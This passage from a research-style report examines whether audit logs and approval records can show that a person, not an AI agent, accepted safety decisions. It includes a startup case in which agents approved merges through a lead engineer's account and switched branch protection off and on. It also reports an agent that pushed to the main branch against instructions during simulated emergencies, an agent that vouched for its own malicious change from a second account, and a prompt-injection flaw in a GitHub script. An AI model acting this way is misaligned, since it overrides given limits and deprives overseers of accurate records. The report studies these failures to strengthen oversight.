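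A valid signature also doesn't prove that a receipt matches the log. Zhou produced receipts that had valid signatures but contradicted the log entries they referred to, for example by giving a different decision or time. The system's own verifier accepted five such receipts because it checked the signature and the log but didn't compare all the fields in the receipt with those in the log entry. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the verifier rejected all five.

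### Entries that never reach the log

A hash chain still verifies if an entry was never written, which can happen by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that approves or refuses the actions of AI agents and keeps each decision in a hash chain. The system answers an agent only after its database has stored the decision. Across 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, Shaw found a matching record for every answer. When Shaw instead let the database confirm each entry before saving it to disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that agents had already received, and every chain still verified.

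A safety register should follow the stricter order and show "accepted" only once the entry is safely stored. The slowdown is trivial at this scale, since Shaw's system handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer on a laptop, and a head of safeguards will make fewer than that in a month.

Shaw also found the opposite error. Several thousand decisions reached the log but got back to the agent too late or not at all, so the log contained permissions for actions that may never have happened. Similarly, only an entry from the filter's own deployment system, not the acceptance of SD-014, can show that the filter changed.

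The software that writes the log can also leave things out. An agent's record usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a harness left a model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 errors, but the harness's own hash chain flagged none, because the record was already false when the chain sealed it.

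Such gaps also arise when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a popular coding harness, dropped some of the model's tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs without any interference from the researchers. Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second log. Dai and colleagues had three people check each record for alterations, and the majority verdict caught only 37% of the altered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

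An outside log is only as independent as the people who run it. Dai and colleagues tested one safeguard by comparing their log with the copies stored by the model's provider, and all 708 calls matched. For most companies, the provider is a separate firm. But when Anthropic's agents run on Claude, Anthropic is both the provider and the company under examination, so an auditor there would need a different second source.

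### What makes a claim auditable

These problems led Zhao to ask when anybody can check a statement about AI agents at all. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reads the evidence:

- the policy that the claim refers to, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
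- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The claim "Our safeguards are properly approved" meets none of the four requirements. Requiring the rule to be fixed in advance stops a company from deciding, after a bad result, that the missing approval was never necessary.

An auditor can then give one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that a covered action broke the policy. It is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every covered action and that every one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

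The third verdict, "undecidable", is needed because two different histories of the same month can leave exactly the same records. Suppose that in one, the head accepted every filter setting. In the other, an engineer also loosened a second filter one night without asking anyone, and no log captured it. An auditor who has only the records must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong about the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong about the first, so an auditor who never wants to be wrong has to answer "undecidable".

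Zhao uses the lemma to prove that evidence must meet three conditions to support a claim. Each proof starts with a history in which the claim is true and builds a second history that has the same records but in which the claim is false.

*Independent coverage* means that some evidence from outside the company's own log rules out an action that nobody recorded. In an otherwise orderly month, a team might add one unaccepted setting and leave it out of the log. If this changes no independent record, the auditor sees the same evidence as in a month when everything was in order, and the lemma applies. A gateway that every change has to pass through could provide the independent record, as long as another team runs it.

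*Approval of the exact content* means that an independent record shows a person approving this particular text. If the only independent record reads "SD-014 accepted", without a digest, it can't show whether the head accepted a cut-off of 0.70 or accepted 0.65 and someone changed the number later. An approval that only the agent recorded is also insufficient, because the record isn't independent. The IETF draft forbids agents to treat a click in their own interface as sufficient authorisation. It suggests that a separate server send the request to the person, such as through an app on their phone, so that the agent never handles the credentials.

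An audit trail needs *completeness*, meaning that no relevant entry is missing, as well as integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints protect only the entries that a company submits. If the company never logged a setting that makes its claim false, every submitted entry still verifies. A company can therefore use all the chains and checkpoints described in the previous sections and still be unable to show that a person decided.

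Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence. One setting in force is enough if the approval log is complete for the relevant period and records no acceptance of that setting. This imbalance is reasonable, but it gives a company a reason to keep poor records, since a missing log can change the finding from a contradiction to "undecidable". Zhao wants auditors to report a lost log as a separate failure, which removes some of that incentive.

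Zhao borrows a long-standing distinction from auditing between whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. With agents, though, the same software often takes the action, logs it and records the approval. The proofs are sound but depend on their assumptions, and Zhao has not yet tried the method on real records. One assumption is especially doubtful for sign-off. In the model, an approval counts as the account holder's own if an independent server records it as coming from a signed-in account, which fails if an agent is working in the head's session. All three conditions are also necessary for a "supported" verdict, but meeting them doesn't guarantee one.

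### Testing the claim that a person accepted every design in force

Nobody can audit the claim "a person accepted every safety design now in force" as worded, because "now" isn't a date, "safety design" could cover almost anything, and "a person" might include the design's author.

The company could limit its claim to all misuse-filter settings in force at noon on 30 April, and to version 2 of its sign-off rules. Those rules require someone on the authorised list, who neither wrote the design nor directed its author, to accept the exact text before it goes live. The claim would also state that the safeguards team and its agents write the register, the identity team runs the server that records approvals, and the infrastructure team runs the deployment service that every setting must pass through. The verdict would follow Zhao's rule.

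The auditor should start with the deployment log rather than the register, because a setting that went live without a record will appear only in the log. An auditor who samples accepted records from the register will find an acceptance for nearly all of them, since a record needs one to be marked as accepted.

Suppose the deployment log lists 12 live settings. In the first case, the approval log contains an earlier acceptance for each setting, from an authorised person, with a digest that matches the live text. The proposer fields and the logs of agents' sessions show that none of the people who accepted the settings wrote or directed the design. The infrastructure team also demonstrates that no setting can reach a filter by another route, so the claim is supported.

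Suppose the deployment service never compared digests, so April's mistaken edit went live. The deployment log shows a cut-off of 0.75 and the digest b83e. The approval log is complete for the year, and its only acceptance of SD-014 is for text 7c1f. The logs therefore contradict the claim, even though the other 11 settings are in order and the register still shows SD-014 as accepted. Losing the records for some of those 11 settings wouldn't change the verdict.

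Finally, suppose the live cut-off is 0.70, as it should be, but the identity team lost the approval log for the week of 12 March while moving it to new storage. The register contains a full entry for the head's acceptance, with the right digest. But the safeguards team and its agents write the register, so the entry isn't independent evidence. The claim is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost week as the reason. Reporting that nobody accepted SD-014 would be a mistake because, as Zhao notes about a similar gap, an approval can be missing from the records even though it happened. The head could accept the text again today, but that would help only with claims about later dates.

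The auditor would also have to return a verdict of undecidable if engineers had an emergency console that could change a filter without going through the deployment service. Even if the records for all 12 settings were perfect, the auditor couldn't rule out an unrecorded thirteenth. Closing that route, or giving the console its own log under another team's control, would support the claim more than adding fields to the register.

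### What no log can show

Even in the supported case, the records show only that the head's account accepted text 7c1f at 14:05 on 12 March, after the system had displayed the comment about English-only tests. They don't show that she read the comment or realised the filter might miss far more harmful requests in other languages. As in Zhao's email example, the records can't show what the approver understood.

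A register could store how long the document was open on the head's screen, but she might have been on the phone rather than reading. A reason written in her own words is better evidence, though an agent can now write a convincing one too. A log also can't recover what she learned elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues can replay the evidence their system displayed to a reviewer, but not anything the reviewer saw outside it. If the head called a tester before she accepted SD-014 and asked about other languages, that call may have been the most careful part of her review, but the trail would not record it.

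Ojewale and colleagues expect investigators in their bank example to interview staff even when the audit trail is complete, because a sequence of events doesn't explain why anyone acted. An auditor who wants to know what the head understood will also have to ask her, preferably while she still remembers.

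## What do approval records show when agents use people's accounts?

An agent working in the head of safeguards' signed-in session could defeat both the guard and the audit trail for SD-014. At the London startup Bashi AI, agents worked through people's accounts every day. Its technical lead, Manji, compared the company's approval records with saved transcripts of the agents' work and reported the results in October 2026. In the last two weeks of the study, all 263 changes to the main branch (the shared version of the code that releases come from) had an approval from a second account. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and nobody can now tell whether Manji or the agent made the decision.

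### One startup, three engineers and many agents

Bashi AI builds software that helps credit funds assess borrowers. Its engineering team is Manji and two software engineers. Prospective clients had asked how it would protect their confidential documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. As evidence that it controls changes, it chose to show that someone other than the author had approved each one.

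Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the same time, each a separate run with its own instructions. One session tracked the work and merged finished pull requests. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others each built a single feature. These sessions acted through Manji's GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the rules protecting the main branch. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

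The study covers the 786 pull requests the team merged between 21 July and 16 October. Manji took GitHub's record of each one and searched about 2,200 session transcripts for the commands that produced the approvals and merges. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. The transcripts go back only to 14 September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, and they come only from Manji's computer.

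Account names already did not reliably show who had written the code. Manji attributes 657 of the 786 pull requests to agents, but only 229 of those were labelled as agent work. The other 428 looked like the technical lead's own work. Transcripts existed for 342 such pull requests and showed that an agent had opened 330 of them.

### What counted as a properly approved merge

GitHub was supposed to enforce the approval rule, at least from late September. Manji checked each merge again from the underlying records, which would also reveal merges made while enforcement was off. A merge passed if it met both of these conditions:

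- An account other than the author's had approved the exact version that the team merged. The approval came before the merge, and it was still valid.
- The required automated test had run on that same version and had finished successfully before the merge.

Suppose an engineer approves a pull request at 10:00, an agent adds a correction at 10:05, the test passes on the corrected version at 10:10, and the agent merges it at 10:11. This merge fails the check because the engineer approved the version without the correction. It would also fail if the engineer had approved the corrected version but the test had finished at 10:12, after the merge.

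The results improved sharply over the twelve weeks. The table leaves out 63 routine updates that a bot proposed, and its last row covers only the main branch.

| Period | Merges | Passed | What the others lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 103 | Nearly always a valid approval, since the test had passed on 379 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | An approval before the merge (14 got one later and 4 never did), and in 4 cases a passing test too |
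| 3 to 16 October | 263 | 263 | Nothing |

Bashi AI was still setting up its process in the first row, and administrators could merge without an approval, so that row is less alarming than it looks. The last row is an achievement, because for two weeks nothing reached the main branch without a passing test and an approval from a second account. An auditor who saw only these numbers would probably conclude that the company had established separation of duties.

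### The 71 approvals

The check compares accounts, so passing it doesn't prove that two people were involved. In a typical case, an engineer's agent built a change and opened a pull request from the engineer's account. Manji's reviewing session examined the change, confirmed that the tests had passed on the current version, and submitted an approval from Manji's account. This satisfied GitHub's rule, which required only an approval from an account other than the author's.

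From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted each of those approvals. Of the 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October, 71 had no other valid approval. Of those 71 changes, 57 carried a label showing that an agent had worked on them. In those 57 cases, one agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval, but the record looked the same as if one engineer had checked another's work.

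Manji had personally made some of the decisions on the 71 changes and let a session pass them on, and had left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so by Zhao's rule the claim that a person approved every merge is undecidable. Manji could easily have created the missing evidence at the time, for example by confirming each decision through an account that no agent could use.

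The remaining 192 merges show stronger signs of human review. Each was approved from an engineer's account, and in 185 cases the pull request came from Manji's agents, so a person may well have been checking an agent's work. But Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to draft reviews, so the 192 can't serve as a count of human decisions either.

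By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes were running in the live product. Manji expects an auditor to read the approvals on these changes as the technical lead's own, and plans to disclose the practice in the description of controls that Bashi AI gives the auditor. Without that disclosure, an auditor would have little reason to ask about it.

A register of safety decisions could have the same problem even with much better entries. If an agent accepted SD-014 through the head's account, only the "agent session" field could show it, and at Bashi AI the only source for that field was transcripts that expired after a month. A company that wants to fill in this field has to decide in advance how long to keep its agents' transcripts, since questions about a safeguard may come up years later.

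### How merges got past the rule

The 18 failures between 28 September and 2 October were mostly deliberate. The team was dealing with a security problem under a recorded emergency procedure, and agents working through an administrator's account switched off enforcement just before individual merges and restored it straight afterwards. In one earlier case, the protection was down for ten seconds. The transcripts contain a matching settings change for every unapproved merge into a protected branch in those five days. Agent sessions made all the settings changes in the transcripts, but the transcripts wouldn't show a change that a person made on GitHub's website.

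An emergency procedure that allows approval after a merge can be reasonable, and 14 of the 18 merges did later receive approval. The danger is that the account bound by the rule could also suspend it. Manji notes that an administrator could abuse this without AI, but agents made it quick and routine.

The second kind of failure was a false record. On 1 October, while enforcement was off, the program that merged pull requests misread a summary of the test results and recorded four merges as having passed the required test. Three had failed it, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The company's change log, which agents had helped write, then listed all four as passing. Anyone who relied on that log would have repeated the mistake. Manji found it by checking GitHub's record of each test.

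Agents also merged changes where the rule didn't apply. They often split a large change into a stack, a chain of pull requests that each build on the one before. On 14 October an engineer approved a stack of eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven into the bottom one in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next pull request in the chain, so the agent merged six of the seven on approvals of earlier versions. Tests on those six started only 8 to 11 minutes later.

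None of this broke the company's rule, which covered only the main branch and releases. When the combined change was ready for the main branch, GitHub cancelled the old approval and the engineer had to approve the new version, so the control worked. But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to the technical lead, who hadn't carried out any of them. The history also can't show whether the engineer reviewed the 1,325 changed lines as a single change as carefully as the eight separate approvals would suggest.

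The company's other defence was to write corrections for its agents into files that later sessions would read. Of the 45 corrections it wrote between 21 September and 8 October, 3 had a technical mechanism behind them, 7 had a partial one, and 35 were only text. An AI model helped sort them and nobody repeated the sorting, so the exact split is uncertain, but a few errors would still leave most of the corrections as text only.

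A small experiment suggests that written instructions alone may not always restrain an agent in an emergency. A developer writing on Karakun's developer site told a coding agent to propose changes through pull requests instead of altering the main branch directly. The agent obeyed during routine work, but in a simulated emergency it altered the main branch directly in 2 of 7 runs. Both times the fix was correct, and the agent had decided that the emergency justified an exception.

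The developer then installed a program that blocked direct changes by agents, and the main branch stayed untouched in six further emergency runs. The program recognises an agent by a marker that coding tools leave in everything they start. A register could use the same marker to fill in its "agent session" field, but an agent that removed the marker would be mistaken for a person.

### What the two engineers said they read

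Manji asked the two engineers about their reviews on 18 October. Asked whether they read and understood every changed line of the pull requests that agents built, one engineer gave a rating of 3 out of 5 and the other a 4. The first explained: "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." (A diff is a list of the lines that a change adds or removes.)

That engineer, whom Manji calls E1, leaves the line-by-line reading to review agents, which also run the tests and draft the review. E1 reads their findings and the text that will appear under E1's name, checks whether the findings are valid, and decides whether to block the change. The other engineer, E2, focuses on the tests the agent wrote and on needless complexity. Neither was confident they could tell whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a given pull request, and they rated their confidence 2 and 3 out of 5.

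E1's method divides the work reasonably and leaves the decision with a person. But Manji points out that someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. If a review agent had not commented that SD-014's harmful test requests were all in English, a head of safeguards who worked like E1 might never have thought about other languages.

Both engineers thought their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. E1 once ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated system had reported a pass. The equivalent for SD-014 would be to try the filter on requests that the drafting agent hadn't chosen.

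E1 also approved two pull requests on 16 October "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and Manji's account merged both changes before anyone had met the condition. E1 later proposed one of the fixes separately.

Conditions are some of the best evidence that an approver has thought about a decision, and here the system ignored them. ISO 26262 has a separate verdict for conditional acceptance. A register without such a status should keep the record at "proposed" until someone meets the condition. Otherwise, if the head of safeguards wrote "accepted, once we have tested it in Spanish and Arabic" beside SD-014, the script that reads the status field would find "accepted" and loosen the filter before anyone had run those tests.

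### How much weight one company's records can bear

Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to write down, and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. The two engineers answered questions from their own manager, which may have made them more polite about the process. No auditor has tested the evidence. The client work is confidential, so outsiders can't examine the transcripts, though Manji intends to release the program that checks merges.

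These limits are serious, but not all of them affect the main finding. An author with a motive to flatter the company would be unlikely to invent 71 approvals by agents in its technical lead's name. The count comes from GitHub's records and saved transcripts, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The survey is weaker because it had only two respondents, and so is any generalisation about how often this happens. Full enforcement lasted two weeks, at a company with three engineers and one person running most of the agents. A large AI developer certainly has more people to ask, and may have stricter identity controls.

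But large developers are also reducing human review of ordinary code. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team, at Anthropic, wants most of its pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Some parts of the team's code always need a person's approval. A company that keeps safety decisions in the same repository as its code should keep them in a part with that requirement.

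### Who executed and who decided in public repositories

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, looked for the same distinction on a much larger scale. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests from public repositories whose developers used coding agents from OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic and two other companies. More than nine in ten of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, when such agents were new. For each one, they identified the account that started the work and the account that merged it, if any.

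Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests with three of the five tools. But automated accounts carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review. The histories show who executed a merge but not who decided on it, so in these 21 cases an agent might have decided alone, or a person might have set the repository to merge anything that passed its tests.

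The study's evidence that people were firmly in charge of merging in 2025 depends on how Chung and Hassan identified agents. They counted an account as an agent's only if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". Manji's account would count as human under this method, yet the transcripts link 310 of its 317 merges from 28 September onward to agents. Chung and Hassan tested their method against GitHub's own labels and found few errors, but those labels also describe the account, so the test couldn't detect an agent using a person's account.

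The study treats the 21 unreviewed merges as an upper limit on how many merges agents decided alone, but this limit holds only for automated accounts. The study can't set a limit on how many merges under human accounts were an agent's decision. It also can't measure how careful the human reviews were because, as the authors acknowledge, a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in the data.

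Other evidence confirms that a good deal of agents' work appears under human accounts, but the total is unknown. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports explicit signs of an agent in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labeled "human-authored" in the collection that Chung and Hassan used. The true share is probably higher, because developers can turn those signs off. In one dispute, the maintainer of a media player rejected a contribution as probably the work of AI. The contributor replied that AI had only completed some lines, and the public evidence wasn't enough to establish who was right.

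A mathematics project has a similar record. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) describes how agents helped turn a proof into a form that a computer can check. Of 2,778 saved changes, 788 carry an agent's name in some form. The other 1,990 appear under people's names alone, at least partly because the early agents used whatever credentials they found on their operators' computers. Nobody was hiding anything, and the project later gave its agents their own identities, but the early record was already misleading.

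*AgenTag* (2026) proposes a way to identify coding agents from patterns in their work, because the submitting account doesn't reliably show who did the work. This might help establish who drafted SD-014, but it would help much less with who accepted it, since an approval can be a single click with no such patterns to analyse.

Separate accounts don't solve the problem either if an agent can open new ones. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that used a second account to vouch for its own malicious change to a public software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. A human maintainer refused the change, according to the report. A register should therefore accept approvals only from accounts that the company itself has issued to people it can identify.

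Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the manuals of four coding agents and GitHub's controls with the legal terms of seven providers. The terms generally make the user responsible for checking what the agent produces, but Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show whether the user had done so. For example, GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change, which GitHub stores elsewhere.

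Cursor can evaluate a change and record the result as an approval, but its terms leave the user responsible for evaluating the suggestion. Farrag and Saber studied what companies publish, so a product might keep records that its manual doesn't mention. The first version of their study made eight claims that something was missing, and outside readers refuted five of them. The second version keeps the finding about missing proof of a check.

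### Approvals that get lost and rejections that don't stop the work

Even a genuine human decision has an effect only if the software carries it out. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested this by requiring an agent to complete what a person approved and not to do what the person rejected.

In the first test, three AI models each handled 100 customer-service cases from a simulated online shop, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models never carried out a rejected action, but they left 7 of the 300 approved actions unfinished. Several times, a model asked again about something the customer had already approved. One of those questions was arguably right, because the price had turned out to be different. In a larger set, 68 of 3,300 approved actions (about 2%) remained unfinished.

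The frameworks that connect models to their tools did worse in some tests. When a person approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's framework carried out only one, in all three tasks and with every model. Another framework, CrewAI, lost 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed certain kinds of paused work. It still had the approvals on file but no longer treated the actions as waiting. After the researchers fixed this, CrewAI carried out all 672. The tests reused a few dozen underlying requests many times, so they reveal a fault but don't show that half of all approvals are lost in practice.

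For SD-014, a lost approval would be harmless, because the filter would stay at its stricter setting. But a lost approval would be dangerous if the record tightened a filter. The head would have accepted the change and the register would show the acceptance, so everyone would think the filter was stricter than it was.

Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that links steps such as "draft a reply", "ask a person" and "send it". They selected 100 that appeared to contain an approval step, and could fairly compare approval with rejection in 59. Four of these treated a rejection as an approval. Three did not check the person's answer, and sent a message to a customer, published a social media post or put a video into production even after the person clicked "reject". The fourth followed the correct path for a rejection but then wrote "Approved" in the status field.

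The researchers chose workflows that they could interpret and test, so four out of 59 isn't an estimate of how often this happens. But all four had a visible approval step, so a check that only confirmed the step was there would have passed them. The fourth workflow's status field showed the opposite of what the person decided. Before a company relies on a register, it can test for this fault by having an authorised person reject a harmless trial record, then checking both the status field and the live system for changes.

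## How good is the judgment behind an approval, human or machine?

Suppose the head of safeguards accepts SD-014 herself, from an account that no agent can use. Her approval is kept on record, and the filter changes exactly as she decided. She may still have been wrong to loosen it. Her approval protects people only if she would probably have noticed a serious flaw in the design, and an AI reviewer might have noticed more.

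### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias, the over-reliance on machines that the EU AI Act's article on human oversight warns about, can lead an approver to follow bad advice or to overlook what the machines missed. For example, the head might accept a cut-off of 0.70 that an agent recommended for a poor reason, or she might miss the lack of tests in other languages because the agents missed it too. Omissions are harder to guard against because nothing on her screen looks wrong.

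*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when an agent asks for permission so often that people click "approve" by reflex. Someone may approve the fortieth request of the day this way without trusting the agent at all. Sending people fewer requests should relieve the fatigue, but it may do little about automation bias, since a person who sees one design a week can still defer to the agent that wrote it.

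Developers report being overloaded. In a survey of about 200 of them, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and only 2% said reviewing such code was generally not challenging. For pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code, 57% looked more closely at whether the change was needlessly large or complex, and half required extra human review for high-risk changes. The most common precaution, reported by 63%, was requiring an approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 21% relied on another developer, and 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The most common precaution is therefore the one that approval fatigue weakens most, and few of these developers kept logs that would show whether this had happened.

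Self-reports can't show how many errors reviewers catch. Dai and colleagues' test, in which readers missed most of the altered agent records, is more direct, but those readers were looking for tampering rather than bad design. A company could measure its own approvers by occasionally slipping a trial record with a known flaw into the queue, as long as that record could never take effect.

### What people do when they review agents' work

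Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only agents had reviewed another 23%. People visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same repositories. The share with visible human participation was almost identical, which does not support the conclusion that people approve agents' work without scrutiny. The kind of participation differed, however.

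| Within the same repositories | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in which a person visibly took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed pull requests that only people reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave an agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written code told an agent what to do, such as fix a failing test. A comment like that shows that somebody noticed the failure, but not that they considered whether the change was a good idea. One engineer at Bashi AI similarly checked a review agent's findings instead of every line.

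The comments are a rough guide to judgment and can overstate or understate it. Duma and colleagues put every comment that wasn't an instruction to an agent or another automated tool into a single category, so a detailed objection counts the same as "thanks". A merge without comments counts as unreviewed, even if the maintainer read every line. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The researchers had to remove 1,044 pull requests from the human group because agents had written them, so authorship labels are unreliable here too.

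The length of a review discussion doesn't show how good the reviewers' judgment was. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked harder or that the code needed more repairs. The number of comments in a register of safety decisions would be ambiguous in the same way, so it couldn't prove that a review was careful.

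### The protection that disappeared at Snowflake

Reviewers can miss the removal of a safeguard even when the danger is well known. On 18 June 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data company, merged a pull request that changed a script in one of its public GitHub repositories. The script ran whenever anyone opened an issue, which is a public bug report or request. It had previously handled the issue's title as plain text, but the new version pasted the title into a command, so a stranger could hide instructions in a title and the script would carry them out.

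Five days later, an AI agent run by the security firm Wiz found the flaw. It used a crafted title to obtain a login token that gave read access to Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. According to Wiz (2026), Snowflake restored the old protection the day it received the report and replaced the token the next day. In a statement that Wiz reproduces, Snowflake confirms the same-day fix and says it found no evidence of unauthorised access.

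It is much less clear who let the change through. Wiz first wrote that GitHub's Copilot had created the flaw. On 17 August it corrected this to say that Copilot had checked the change and found nothing wrong, and that it was "unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted". GitHub rejects the corrected version too, saying that a person wrote the faulty code and that Copilot Autofix, the tool in question, neither reviewed nor contributed to it, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*.

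The confusion began because GitHub had combined all the changes in the pull request into one entry, which misleadingly listed Copilot as a co-author. Copilot had contributed a fix to a different file.

Unblocked's *The Snowflake Copilot Autofix Incident*, a post on a software vendor's blog, says that a human reviewer and an AI reviewer both approved the change. Neither Wiz's account nor Snowflake's statement mentions a person's approval, so this detail needs better support before anyone relies on it. Wiz does report that GitHub's automated security scan covered the faulty script and failed to flag it.

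According to Unblocked, the failure happened because nobody remembered why the protection was there. Nygard proposed decision records for this situation, and a short one beside the script might have helped. But a reviewer didn't need to know the script's history to spot the problem. The Next Web reports that GitHub had published a warning against this pattern in July 2025, a month before a Snowflake engineer wrote the faulty lines. The pull request's title described an update to some workflows, which gave nobody a reason to look for a lost protection. A safety register could require each proposal to state, at the top, which existing protection it removes or weakens. For SD-014, that line would read "blocks three fewer harmful test requests in every hundred".

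### The case for an AI reviewer that can accept

If people are overloaded and miss things, a company might do better to let an agent decide. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes this argument for ordinary code in *The End of Code Review* (2026). Code review is meant to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and Monperrus argues that agents can now do all of these at lower cost. They can hold the full file, the tests and the history of the code in view at once, and they work equally carefully at any hour.

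Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it is the worst arrangement. Agents produce long, plausible changes with errors that aren't obvious from reading the code, and close scrutiny takes so much effort that people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. As agents improve, the review queue grows and reviewers have less time for each change. Developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus proposes having an independent agent review the code and call in a person only when it is unsure or the risk is high.

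This is a position paper with no new data. To support its claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, it cites a 2015 article about code review at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. Its claim about volume has much better support. In a post on its source control (the software that stores and tracks its code), Anthropic (2026) reports merging about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. Even at five minutes each, reviewing the September changes would take more than 300 people working eight hours a day.

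The team behind Claude Code, which keeps its code separately, has had encouraging results. Several agents look for bugs in each pull request, other agents vote on whether each finding is real, and unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Wang reports that from June to September the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by over 40%. The models were also improving in those months and there was no comparison group, so the improvement can't all be credited to the review process. Still, less human reading per change evidently didn't lead to a large increase in visible failures.

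Agents can also be more persistent than people. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

Commercial tools have begun to let AI give some approvals. In September, GitHub added an option to count Copilot's approvals towards the required number, though it is still in public preview. GitHub says that administrators can restrict the option to certain files, and that a new change cancels Copilot's approval just as it would a person's. A company could therefore let Copilot approve edits to its documentation but not to its safety register. OpenAI also lets a separate agent approve some of its coding agent's actions in place of the user, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026).

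An agent would review the numbers in SD-014 better than the head could. It could rerun every test and try thousands of new requests in fifty languages overnight. A company that didn't use agents this way would be wasting a good check, but letting an agent accept the record is a separate proposal.

### Why the argument is weaker for safety decisions

Design approvals are mostly free of the pressure of volume. A company may merge 30,000 code changes in a day, but its head of safeguards might accept three designs in a week. She could spend half a day on each and still have most of the week left. Monperrus reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer. He also recommends using decision records and dedicated design reviews for judgments about a system's long-term structure. If he is right about ordinary code, people would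 have more time for records like SD-014.

The Claude Code team can also experiment with less human review because it learns quickly when it has gone too far. It tracks how many changes it undoes and how many incidents occur, and can restore human review if either number rises. But if the filter let a harmful request through unnoticed, nobody would know to undo SD-014. A company that stopped having people accept its safeguards might see no change in its figures for years, and couldn't tell whether the safeguards were working or their failures were being missed.

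#### Can models tell a good safety proposal from a bad one?

The closest thing to a direct test is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measured how often AI models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each answering a question of the kind that might have motivated a real project. Four researchers independently scored the proposals for a question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points, so most of the comparisons should have been relatively easy.

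The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have agreed on 77%. Guessing would give about 50%, and with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best result might be luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both scored near chance. Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Fable 5, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this.

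The best model's errors were also unevenly spread. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but, by subtraction, on only about 4 of the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they most resemble a safety decision such as SD-014, where the approver has to choose among several cut-offs for one filter. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question. A model that does this might favour whichever design does most to "reduce wrongful refusals", because that was the task.

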